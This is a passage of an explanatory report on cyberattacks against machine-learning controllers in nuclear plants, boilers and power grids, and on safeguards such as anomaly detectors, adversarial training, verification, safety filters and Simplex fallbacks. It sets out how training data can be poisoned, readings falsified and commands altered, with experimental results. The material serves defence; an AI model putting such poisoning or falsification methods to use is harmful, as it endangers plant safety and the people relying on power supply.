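Stealing a model gives an attacker the private copy needed to search for harmful sensor errors, though the theft itself does no immediate damage. A thief could copy the file, or an insider could query the running model and train an imitation. Spirito and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker sends simulated plant data through the whole decision system, which they call unlikely but possible. Stolen training records are also useful to an attacker because they show which measurements move together, and so which false values would look consistent.

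### Commands changed after the decision

An attacker can change the model's commands on their way to the equipment without tampering with the model itself. In the earlier steam example, the model might send a setpoint of 535 °C and the attacker might change it to 555 °C, so the PID loop would hold the steam at the higher temperature. This attack requires no knowledge of machine learning, and training the model to resist false readings does not protect against it.

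Spirito and colleagues rate the skill needed for this as medium. The attacker has to know roughly which values would set off an alarm, but not how the controller computes its outputs.

The altered command can also corrupt the next model. If the historian stores the command as the model sent it, the records will show a setpoint of 535 degrees followed by steam at 555. A policy trained on those records may learn that the loop runs 20 degrees hot and send a setpoint of 515 when the target is 535. Once the attacker stops altering commands, the steam will be too cool.

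### The Idaho experiments

*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes tests of some of these attacks on models intended for advanced nuclear reactors. The work came from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear energy laboratory, and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The testbed connected a simulated pressurized water reactor to a PLC, a training database, a computer that ran the learned models and another for the attacker. In this type of reactor, heat from the core boils water in steam generators, and pumps supply feedwater to replace what boils away.

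The design had four kinds of model:

- a malfunction detector, which reconstructs 70 plant variables and raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the readings
- a classifier, which decides whether a steam generator is running steadily or changing
- a forecaster, which predicts the steam generator's water levels, flows and valve positions
- a strategy selector, which would choose the control action

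The researchers left out the strategy selector, reasoning that they could infer the actions from the other models. They built two versions of each remaining model, one tuned by hand and the other by AutoML, software that tries many designs and keeps the best. They then ran a total of 18 attacks on the training data, the live readings and the model files.

The imagined attacker is an outsider working at the plant during a reactor outage, who has a wired connection to the control network and knows the system thoroughly. The attacker disguises the tampering as routine retraining. The experiments therefore begin after the attacker has overcome most of the obstacles.

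To test poisoning, the researchers set the feedwater flow into one steam generator to its highest recorded value throughout the training data, which covered seven hours of power repeatedly moving between 100% and 70%. After retraining, the malfunction detector and the classifier worked almost as well as before, but the forecaster did noticeably worse, as measured by mean absolute error.

| Forecaster and test data | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
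|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned, training data | 0.0600 | about 0.14 |
| Hand-tuned, live data, steady power | 0.2023 | below 3.25 |
| Hand-tuned, live data, changing power | 0.1992 | 5.0167 |
| AutoML, training data | 0.0116 | 0.0974 |
| AutoML, live data, steady power | 0.0166 | 3.2476 |
| AutoML, live data, changing power | 0.0138 | 7.1770 |

Errors rose far less on training data than on live data, presumably because the training data contained the same false values the model had learned. An engineer who checked only the AutoML forecaster's training error of 0.0974 would have had little warning of its error of 7.18 on live data.

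The same poisoning also caused opposite errors in the two forecasters. The hand-tuned one predicted too little flow, which might lead a controller to add water until it overfilled the steam generator. The AutoML one predicted about 210 kilograms per second too much, which might lead a controller to supply too little water and let the steam generator run dry. These consequences are inferences, because the test did not include a strategy selector. Spirito and Lamb expect that relief valves, emergency injection and the plant's other steam generators would compensate, and that the most likely outcome is a shutdown and an investigation. Damage to the core would require further attacks on the safety systems.

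This is good evidence that bad records can ruin a forecast without setting off a separate malfunction detector, but poor evidence that such an attack would be hard to detect, because a simple check would catch a flow stuck at its maximum while reactor power falls by 30%. Spirito and Lamb describe hidden triggers but don't test them, and they publish no measurements of the effect of tampering with model files.

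*Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, the journal article on this work, concludes that AutoML and hand-tuned models are similarly resilient and that neither is inherently more secure. The forecasting results do not support this well. When power was changing, poisoning multiplied the AutoML forecaster's error by about 520 and the hand-tuned forecaster's by about 25. Results from a single kind of poisoning are not enough to show that either method is safer or that the two are equal.

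### How hard each attack is

The two Idaho-led assessments disagree about how hard it is to falsify live readings. Spirito and Lamb consider this the likeliest attack because the tools are easy to obtain. They rank poisoned training data second. Attacks on the model itself come last, partly because they require specialist knowledge and partly because retraining tends to overwrite the changes. Spirito and colleagues had earlier rated false readings as the attack that needs the most skill. A detection system may classify one odd sensor as broken, so the attacker has to coordinate false readings from several.

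The disagreement mostly comes from different assumptions about the attacker's goal. In Spirito and Lamb's test, falsifying the position of a single feedwater valve was enough to make the plant appear to malfunction, which could prompt an unnecessary shutdown. Pushing a reactor towards damage while everything looks normal would take the kind of coordinated attack that Spirito and colleagues considered.

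An attacker may only want to force a shutdown, and keeping a model in advisory mode does not remove this risk if operators have to follow its warnings. Spirito and colleagues describe a hypothetical small reactor on a military base whose monitoring system cannot control anything. The base's rules require operators to reduce the reactor to a safe, low-power state if the system reports more than five anomalies in an hour, so an attacker who can produce six false alarms within an hour can reduce the base's power supply.

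Idaho led the 2021 assessment with three universities, though it appears on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, another US government laboratory. Sandia's *nuclear energy cybersecurity by design* describes HAZCADS, a method for studying cyber risk at nuclear plants that Sandia developed with EPRI. HAZCADS combines conventional estimates of accident probability with a systematic search for unsafe control actions, and applies to digital systems in general.

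### Whether attackers can get in

All these attacks require access to the plant's control systems or its suppliers, and attackers have gained such access before. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant by altering their controllers' commands. Cyberattacks caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Triton, malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, reached even the safety instrumented system. Spyware has also entered computers at nuclear plants in Germany and India, though Spirito and Lamb note that it did not directly compromise the core control systems.

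Some recent attackers have needed much less effort, because the controllers were directly reachable from the internet. In CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published on 7 April, US agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were exploiting such devices. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* (2026), reports that the targets included energy and water companies and that several organisations suffered disruption and financial losses. On 22 July the agencies added guidance on detecting malicious changes to reusable blocks of controller code. In a conventional controller, changing one of these blocks is similar to replacing a model file, because the change affects every program that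 uses the block.

A wave of attacks on water utilities followed. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out or cut controllers off. Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for long periods. CISA warned that even well-run utilities could have undocumented cellular modems that an installer had added. Investigators have not publicly said who attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota.

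On 19 August, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens S7 controllers in sectors that included power generation and distribution (NSA, 2026). Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies have not identified the attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, the tools could read and write a controller's memory and program, and the agencies think the attackers were studying their targets to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attack.

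AI makes controllers easier to reach. ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'* reports that CISA believes AI-generated scripts greatly reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs. AI also helps people find previously unknown flaws. POWER Magazine reports that an Anthropic model found thousands this year, and that utilities can take months or years to install a patch because it may require a planned outage and a regulator's approval. The same models can help defenders write patches, but they cannot shorten the wait for an outage.

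No publicly known attack appears to have targeted a learned controller in a working plant or grid. The campaigns described above all targeted conventional equipment. An attack on a learned controller could have gone unnoticed, because a poisoned model can look like one that has drifted, or unreported, because companies rarely publish their failures. But learned controllers are also rare, and attackers have plenty of easier targets.

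### Why an attacker would bother with the model

An attacker who can already write to a PLC can open a valve directly, so they probably have no reason to corrupt a neural network for a quick act of sabotage. The 2026 attackers, for example, disrupted water utilities by changing passwords.

An attacker has reason to target the model when they want to remain hidden or cannot reach the PLC. A plant may guard its level 1 controllers closely but keep its training data on a server that analysts, contractors and the vendor can reach. The learned controller has permission to move the valves, so its commands pass through the plant's defences as ordinary traffic. A poisoned model also leaves no foreign program on the PLC for investigators to find.

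The 2026 campaigns still matter for learned controllers because, in many designs, the PLC supplies the model's readings and carries out its commands. An intruder in the PLC can therefore falsify the readings or change the commands without knowing that the plant uses a model. VPN Central's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* reports that the FBI found cases in which attackers had copied controllers' project files. Those files describe how a process works, which would be useful to someone planning a subtler attack.

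### Shared cloud platforms

Attackers could reach many grid batteries faster through a cloud platform than by breaking into plants one at a time. Companies called optimizers often use such platforms to control many batteries and trade their output on the owners' behalf. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, published in September 2026, examines an analysis of this risk by Centrii, a London security firm. The analysis applies whether or not the optimizers' software uses machine learning.

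Centrii estimates that an attacker would need 1,500 battery units to cause a major blackout in Texas, or 400 in Great Britain. Britain has about 6.8 gigawatts (GW) of batteries in roughly 1,400 units, so 400 average units total 1.9 GW. This is slightly more than the 1.8 GW that Rafael Narezzi, Centrii's chief executive, gives as the largest sudden loss the grid can absorb. A loss well beyond that could push the frequency below 48.8 hertz, where relays start disconnecting customers automatically.

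The estimate for Texas does not follow from the same reasoning. The units there average one megawatt, so 1,500 of them total only 1.5 GW, and Narezzi says the Texas grid can absorb a larger loss than Britain's can. The number makes more sense if the batteries switch from full discharge to full charge, which removes 1.5 GW of supply and adds 1.5 GW of demand. But then fewer than 200 units would be enough in Britain.

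A third, much lower estimate comes from Centrii, which extrapolates from a 2025 study by Afzal and colleagues that 11 to 21 units of 2 megawatts could destabilise a regional grid. Their combined power is at most 42 megawatts, about 3% of the 1,320 megawatts that Britain's grid can lose without its frequency leaving the legal limits. So few units could plausibly upset a small network or worsen an existing oscillation, but they could not black out Britain simply by switching off. Moreover, the 2025 result was about pushing frequency outside its normal range, which is much less serious than a blackout. Help Net Security notes that Centrii does not reconcile the low estimate with the high ones.

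Centrii also estimates a 92.1% chance of an attack affecting at least a million people by 2031. No such attack has happened yet. The estimate comes from 10,000 runs of a simulation that uses assumed rates of successful intrusion and an assumed 15% yearly improvement in attackers' abilities. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't make these assumptions more accurate.

The argument about concentration is more convincing than the numbers. The number of batteries matters little if a few logins control them all. Narezzi looks instead at the smallest set of platforms whose combined fast-acting power exceeds what the grid can lose. If three platforms each controlled 600 MW of discharging batteries, an attacker who shut down all three would remove 1.8 GW. Switching the batteries on just two of them from discharging to charging would cause a swing of 2.4 GW.

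A shared learned model would concentrate risk in a similar way. A poisoned data set would affect one site if each site trained its own controller on its own records, but if a vendor trained one model for all of them, the sites could make the same mistake at the same time, and the effects on the grid would add up.

Operators might not recognise the attack, because batteries routinely earn money by changing their output in under a second. Narezzi suggests looking at the timing of the power instead of its size. A battery that is supporting the grid counteracts a change in frequency, as a governor does, while a hostile one would amplify it. If batteries at several sites start amplifying an oscillation and have only their control platform in common, someone should check that platform, although a badly tuned controller can also amplify an oscillation by accident.

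Telling a cyberattack from an ordinary failure can take a long time. After Spain's blackout of 28 April 2025, a 49-member panel took eleven months to conclude that oscillations and failures of voltage control and protection had caused it, and that there had been no cyberattack. The plants that tripped first had kept no recordings, so the investigators had to estimate what made them trip. With a learned controller, investigators would also need the version of the model that was running at the time and its training data, and a controller that retrains every day may have overwritten both.

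## Technical safeguards around a learned controller

Finding out whether a dangerous command came from an attacker, bad training data or a broken sensor can take months, so a plant's safeguards have to work whatever the cause. Engineers can place them at several points between the sensor and the valve. Some check the readings before the controller uses them, some make the controller more robust to false readings, and the rest check its commands or take control away from it. A later safeguard can catch what an earlier one missed, but only if the two do not depend on the same false data.

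### Checking the measurements

The simplest check is to measure the same thing more than once. Suppose three thermometers in a steam pipe read 539, 540 and 541 °C, and the controller uses the middle value. If an attacker changes the first reading to 500, the middle value is still 540, whereas the average would fall to 527. To move the middle value by more than a degree, the attacker has to falsify two of the three readings, which takes little extra effort if all the thermometers report through the same PLC. Extra sensors cost money and need maintenance but hardly affect performance.

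Other checks test whether the readings are physically possible. One is the residual check in state estimation, and a simpler one rejects any reading that changes faster than the equipment can. These checks catch crude falsifications but miss false readings that agree with each other and small errors within the meters' tolerance. Tighter thresholds catch more false readings but raise more false alarms, probably most often in a real emergency, when the plant is behaving unusually and the controller depends most on its readings.

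Anomaly detectors learn from data what normal operation looks like. Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, tested such detectors on a working research reactor at Purdue University, in a project for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They recorded 67 plant signals and 11 computer and network signals during normal operation and staged events such as falsified readings and floods of network traffic. The best detector was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It classified 20 seconds of data at a time.

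On the kinds of event it had trained on, the detector found 1,246 of 1,252 abnormal windows and raised no false alarm in 37,560 normal ones. On new kinds of event it found only 1,179 of 1,540. Researchers often combine misses and false alarms in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of events that the detector finds. With no false alarms, precision on the new events was 1, and recall was 1,179 / 1,540 = 0.77. This gives an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.998 on the familiar events.

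The higher score is probably inflated. Each 20-second window started one second after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared 19 seconds of data. If the team shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, as its account suggests, the test set contained near-copies of training windows.

A second detector, for floods of network traffic, at first failed on new data. The processor had happened to run hotter while the team recorded normal operation, so when it ran hot again during a new attack, the detector classified everything as normal. The researchers traced the fault by inspecting the detector's decision trees, and it worked once they had corrected the signal. A third detector, meant to distinguish kinds of abnormal event, put all 7,522 new windows in the same class and was wrong about 5,981 of them. An operator using such a system might learn that something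 is wrong but not what kind of event it is.

### Looking for a secret signal

A company that runs many small batteries and solar installations as one "virtual power plant" often does not know the layout of the local grid, so it has less to check its readings against. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company create its own check by slightly varying some devices' output in a secret pattern and looking for the effect in voltages measured at other devices.

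Suppose raising one battery's output by 10 kilowatts normally raises a neighbour's voltage by 0.001 per unit. The company changes the output by +10, −10, −10 and +10 kilowatts, so it expects voltage changes of +1, −1, −1 and +1 thousandths. It multiplies each expected change by the measured one and adds the results. Genuine readings of +1.2, −0.9, −1.1 and +0.8 give a total of 4.0. Fake readings of +0.3, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.2 give only 0.3, because the attacker did not know the pattern. The alarm sounds when the total falls below a threshold set between 0.3 and 4.0.

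The method can also reveal altered commands, since a battery that never received the real setpoint doesn't produce the pattern. However, an attacker who adds a constant error to the true readings doesn't affect how they change over time, so this test alone could miss a small, steady falsification.

Algikar and colleagues simulated feeders with 13 and 123 buses under a mix of three kinds of attack: false readings, altered setpoints and blocked measurements. A learned policy chose how strongly to probe, guided in some versions by a game-theoretic model of the attacker. The F1 scores below are averaged over the three kinds of attack, first with attackers whose behaviour changed over time, then with the feeder rewired as well.

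| Method | 13 buses, changing attacker | 13 buses, also rewired | 123 buses, changing attacker | 123 buses, also rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (a reinforcement-learning method) with game theory | 0.650 | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.717 |
| TD3 alone | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.513 | 0.520 |
| PPO with game theory | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.649 | 0.587 |
| PPO alone | 0.625 | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.632 |
| Random probing | 0.606 | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.517 |
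| Conventional residual check | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

These scores measure how well each method identified the type of attack, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 30% of attacks went undetected. The residual check was at a disadvantage because its designers meant it to detect changes rather than classify them. The scores had standard deviations of about 0.07 to 0.26 over the ten runs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

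The evidence for probing is stronger than the evidence for the game theory. Adding the attacker model improved TD3 and worsened PPO in every condition, so the paper's conclusion that the combination consistently beats reinforcement learning alone holds only for TD3. On the smaller feeder, random probing did nearly as well as the best method.

Algikar and colleagues did not test an attacker who manipulates several devices together or tries to forge the pattern. The method also relies on voltages responding predictably to small changes, so the company has to recalibrate it after a large change in load or wiring. While running, it constantly causes slight disturbances to output and voltage.

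### Training against an attacker

Measurement checks let small errors through, so engineers also try to make the policy less sensitive to them. Adversarial training does this by attacking the policy while it learns. Let *J*(*θ*, *φ*) be the total reward expected when the controller has parameters *θ* and the attacker has parameters *φ*. Training looks for

max over *θ* of [ min over *φ* of *J*(*θ*, *φ*) ]

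In adversarial training, the inner optimization finds the attack that most reduces a given controller's performance, and the outer optimization finds the controller that performs best under its own worst attack. For example, suppose controller X scores 100 normally and 20 under its worst attack, while controller Y scores 90 and 60. Ordinary training selects X, while adversarial training selects Y, even though Y scores 10 points lower in normal operation.

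*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of this defence on grids. The simulated attacker disconnected lines instead of falsifying measurements. It could cut one line every 50 five-minute steps, and used reinforcement learning to choose which of about a sixth of the grid's lines to cut. The target was an agent that had won a 2020 L2RPN contest. The agent ran a grid of 36 substations for up to 864 steps, or three days.

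| Agent's training | Steps survived, no attack | Random outages | Outages favouring loaded lines | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random outages | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker helped in every test, including the one without an attack. Training on random outages did not help against the learned attacker, for much the same reason that testing with random sensor noise does little to show how a controller handles errors chosen by an attacker.

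The attacks also worked on agents the attacker had never trained against. An attacker trained on the contest winner cut the winner's survival from 790 steps to 18 and the third-placed agent's from 451 to 98. An attacker trained on a weak agent reduced the winner's survival only to 444. Someone without a copy of the target could therefore train an attack on another strong controller, so keeping the design secret gives limited protection.

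Pan and colleagues trained the attacker first, then held it fixed while the agent learned to resist it. They did this instead of solving the full max-min problem because earlier research had found that training both in turn was slow and did not make agents more robust. The retrained agent never faced a new attacker trained to beat it. Even against the original attacker, it lasted only 333 steps, a little over a day, before a blackout.

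Later results are encouraging but leave the same gap. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), agents that trained with an opponent earned lower rewards during training, but the rewards varied less over five runs. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, though a consistent agent can still have a weakness. Chung and Zhang trained voltage controllers that resisted both kinds of attack used in their study. They introduced the attacks only after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, because strong attacks at the start made learning unstable.

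Adversarial training relies on real attacks resembling those used in training. An attacker can defeat it with a larger false reading or a different kind, and it doesn't protect against someone who changes the controller's commands after it issues them or replaces the model file. The training can reduce normal performance, but it slightly improved performance in both grid studies, although Chung and Zhang's controllers sometimes switched equipment more often.

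### Proving what a network will do

Testing with more attacks may expose more weaknesses, but it can't show that none remain. Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given range. In the earlier example with four voltmeters, the controller connects a capacitor bank if its score is above zero, and the true score is 0.03. Errors of up to 0.005 in each reading can lower the score by at most 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. The score therefore stays at or above 0.01, and the controller correctly connects the bank for every combination of such errors, including untested ones.

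A neural network is harder to check because its response is not a single straight-line formula. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number (active) or replace a negative one with zero (inactive). For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to one such formula, which a program can check much as it checks the voltmeter score. But 20 units allow up to about a million (2²⁰) patterns. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* describes exact methods that search these patterns for the largest violation of a limit, and notes that they scale poorly.

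Faster methods calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the output but may be wider than necessary. For example, max(0, *x*) − *x* is always zero when *x* is between 0 and 1. But if a program bounds the two terms separately, each lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for the difference is −1 to 1. A controller may therefore be safe even when such a method fails to prove it. A loose bound can still be useful. If a program proves that a line rated at 500 MW never carries more than 508 MW, engineers know that any overload is at most 8 MW.

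How large a network researchers can verify depends on the range of inputs and the condition they are checking. The best-known proofs about a learned controller concern a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose networks have 300 ReLUs each. Chung and Zhang's voltage controller has 2,048 hidden units, and they support it with tests, not a proof. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) formally verifies a network that assesses stability on small power systems, but relies on sampling for medium-sized ones because of the computation involved. It argues that the small-system proofs and the sampling together make the result for medium systems almost certain. This is too confident, because random samples can easily miss a network's worst errors.

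Verification tools are improving, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The tools have handled image classifiers much larger than the aircraft networks, but usually only for tiny changes to a particular picture, while a plant needs a proof over a wide range of operating conditions. The evidence so far supports proofs for small controllers and small grids, but not for a controller that runs a whole boiler or a national transmission network.

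Where a proof is possible, it is a strong defence against hidden triggers. Ordinary tests would probably miss a trigger that occurs once in a million records, but a proof over the full range of readings covers it. The proof holds only for the property and range that engineers specify. A proof about one decision does not cover the effect of a hundred decisions in a row, and it does not hold if a false reading falls outside the chosen range. It also applies to only one exact model file, which matters to a certifier and means that a controller that retrains every day needs a new proof each time. Engineers may have to choose a smaller network that performs somewhat worse to make verification possible.

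### Filtering each command

A safety filter avoids the need to prove anything about the policy, because it checks each command after the policy has chosen it. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is to find the permitted action closest to the one proposed:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to *h*(next state) ≥ 0

Here *u*ₚ is the command that the policy proposes, *u* is the command that the filter sends, and *h* is the distance from the limit. For a line, *h* is its rating minus the flow. If the proposed command is safe, the filter sends it unchanged.

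Take a line rated at 500 MW that now carries 470 MW, which leaves room for 30. The policy wants to raise plant A's output by 60 MW and plant B's by 20, with plants elsewhere reducing theirs to match. Each extra megawatt from A adds 0.6 MW to the line, and each from B adds 0.2. The proposal would add 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 40 MW, which is 10 too many. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives a formula for the nearest safe action when there is one linear limit. Applied here, it reduces the two plants' increases in proportion to their effect on the line:

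reduction = excess flow / (0.6² + 0.2²) × (0.6, 0.2) = 10 / 0.4 × (0.6, 0.2) = (15, 5)

The filter therefore allows 45 MW from A and 15 from B, which together add exactly 30 MW to the line.

If the meter can be off by up to 10 MW either way, the true flow could be as high as 480 MW, so the filter can allow only 20 MW more.

| Meter error allowed for | Room on the line | Plant A | Plant B | Total increase |
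|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 MW | +45 MW | +15 MW | 60 MW |
| 10 MW | 20 MW | +30 MW | +10 MW | 40 MW |
| 15 MW | 15 MW | +22.5 MW | +7.5 MW | 30 MW |

Each megawatt of margin for possible error reduces the line's usable capacity by one megawatt and, in this case, requires two megawatts of extra generation from the plants. Ordinary meter error has no strict maximum, so engineers have to choose how much to allow for. If the error's standard deviation is 5 MW, a 10 MW margin is too small about one time in 44, and a 15 MW margin about one time in 740.

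An attacker can falsify a reading by more than the margin. If the attacker changes the 470 MW reading to 440 MW, the filter calculates 60 MW of room, subtracts 10 MW for error and lets the whole proposal through. The line then carries 510 MW. Keeping the line within its rating would require a margin of at least 30 MW, which would leave that much capacity unused whenever there was no attack.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) covers the general case, in which a filter has only an estimate of the true state and a bound on the estimate's error. The filter compensates by enforcing a stricter condition. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tried a similar method on a Segway that estimated its position with a camera. Their guarantees depend on the size of the measurement error, as the margin in the example does.

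Checking only the next step can also leave too little time to stop. A common remedy, set out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), limits how fast the process may approach the edge:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is a function that grows with *h*. If *α*(*h*) is a tenth of *h* per minute, a line with 30 MW to spare may gain at most 3 MW a minute, and one with 10 MW to spare at most 1. The filter still needs equipment that can respond. *Power System CBFs* (2026) therefore includes the limits of the actuators in its version for power systems, along with a defined set of disturbances. If a generator cannot reduce its output fast enough, or a disturbance is larger than those in the set, there may be no safe command to choose.

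In one grid simulation, a safety filter did not keep lines within their limits. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a filter that simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected it if a line would be overloaded. After a forced line outage on a 14-bus grid, the policy survived an average of 50 of 200 steps without the filter and 158 with it. But the filtered policy's average peak loading was still 114% of the limit, even though the paper describes the filter as enforcing safety at every step. This is probably because the filter replaced a rejected action with no action, which does not relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded.

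Another of Malik's controllers, which made decisions at two levels, survived all 200 steps with an average peak of 85%. The filter intervened only about once in four runs, so most of the improvement came from better proposals. On a larger grid, even the unfiltered policy survived to the end, so that test was too easy to show whether the filter helps. The paper is also inconsistent about what the filter does after it rejects a proposal, so its figures deserve some caution.

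Filters can also reduce performance in less obvious ways. In the obstacle-avoidance simulations of *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many paths ended at the edge of an obstacle instead of at their destination. A grid controller could similarly keep trying to send more power down a full line when rerouting would work better. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, argue that filters with fixed settings, added after training, are often too restrictive. They train the controller and the filter's settings together, which should waste less capacity but makes the filter less independent of the controller it checks.

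Finding the nearest safe action can take too long when there are many controls, so *FAITH* (2026) trains another neural network to approximate that action. Errors in this network can make the resulting action unsafe, and an attacker could look for inputs that fool both it and the controller.

Filters suit grids better than boilers because engineers can calculate the effect of a switching action from the power-flow equations. For a furnace, the best available prediction may come from the same learned simulator used to train the policy, so a filter there may have to rely on simple fixed limits, like those in the heat-rate software described earlier. If the filter runs next to the policy, an attacker can change the command after the check. A filter in the local controller beside the valve would check the altered command.

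### Handing over to a simpler controller

A filter corrects one command at a time, which is little help if the policy keeps producing bad ones. The Simplex architecture, which predates modern machine learning, takes control away from such a policy. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes three parts: an uncertified advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and decision module beforehand. In a coal plant, the baseline could be the existing PID loops.

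The decision module has to switch while the fallback controller can still save the situation. Suppose steam must stay below 565 °C and can warm by at most 3 °C a minute. The module checks once a minute, the fallback needs two minutes to stop the rise, and the thermometer may be wrong by 2 °C. Then

switching temperature = 565 − 3 × (1 + 2) − 2 = 554 °C

Switching to the fallback at 564 °C would be too late, even though the steam would still be within its limit. The learned controller therefore cannot use the hottest 11 degrees of the permitted range. A slower fallback or a worse thermometer would make that unusable range larger.

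For a complex process, engineers need a better way to find the switching point. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues start from a mathematical proof that the baseline controller can keep the system safe from any state in a certain region, then use it to work out automatically when to switch. They tested the method in a detailed simulation of a microgrid (a small local grid), with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the advanced controller. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network, and they report that the switching conditions were not overly conservative.

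The trigger for replacing the learned model must not depend on that model. A module that relied on the policy's confidence estimate would not switch if an attacker had trained the policy to be confidently wrong. If it used the policy's forecast of the steam temperature, a poisoned forecast of 545 °C could hide a real rise to 560 °C. The module needs its own calculation and preferably its own thermometer and computer, because even a sound rule can give the wrong result when its readings are false.

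In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks that need no information about how either the learned controller or the baseline works, so engineers don't have to verify the baseline in advance. In one case study, the checks prevented collisions among a group of F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. This approach would be useful in plants whose best fallback is hard to verify, such as a model predictive controller, but the checks still need a sound model of the process and accurate readings.

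Someone also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it on its mistakes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows a return once the system is safe and stable. In a plant under attack, an automatic return could let the attacker provoke one switch after another, and retraining on those events would let the attacker influence the training data. It seems safer to wait until someone has found the cause.

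The main drawback of switching to the fallback controller is losing whatever the learned controller was saving. A fallback that nobody uses can also become poorly tuned as the plant changes. The cooling trials avoided this by alternating the two controllers daily. Operators can use the same switching mechanism to take over by hand.

### The protection system

If all of this fails, the protection system can still trip the machine or disconnect the line, whatever the cause. Because it is independent, it adds more safety than another layer of the same kind would. Suppose a filter and a trip each fail to stop one dangerous command in 100. Both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but if they rely on the same thermometer and an attacker falsifies it, they fail together.

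The trip is reliable only if its own sensors are accurate, its settings are correct and its breaker or valve works. Remote access puts the settings at risk, since an attacker who can raise a trip temperature from 565 °C to 600 °C has in effect removed the protection. A physical switch that blocks changes to the settings prevents this attack, but a technician then has to visit the site for every legitimate change.

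Protection also acts only when the plant reaches a limit. It would not stop a poisoned policy from wasting fuel or wearing out a valve with thousands of unnecessary movements. And an attacker who wants a shutdown may be trying to cause a trip. A well-protected plant therefore still needs the earlier safeguards, because blocking a dangerous command before it causes a trip keeps the generator on the grid.

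## The case for continuous human supervision

Filters, fallback controllers and trips act only on the quantities that engineers chose to monitor. A person might notice something else, and the argument for having someone supervise a learned controller whenever it runs starts from that possibility. It has four premises:

- nobody can list in advance every failure that lies outside the training data
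- people have information that the model lacks
- someone has to be accountable for what the plant does
- operators need manual skill for when the automation stops

All four arguments are at least partly true, but they support different kinds of supervision, and none shows that a person has to approve every command.

### Testing the premises

It is hard to list every possible failure in advance, as the sudden loss of demand in July 2024 showed. Operators still brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitor banks, so people can apply a familiar tool to an unfamiliar event. But some automatic safeguards don't need a list of failures either. A high-temperature trip works whether the cause is wet coal, a poisoned model or a stuck valve. The argument for human supervision is more persuasive when no preset limit covers the harm, for example when a controller slowly wears out a valve by moving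 it too often.

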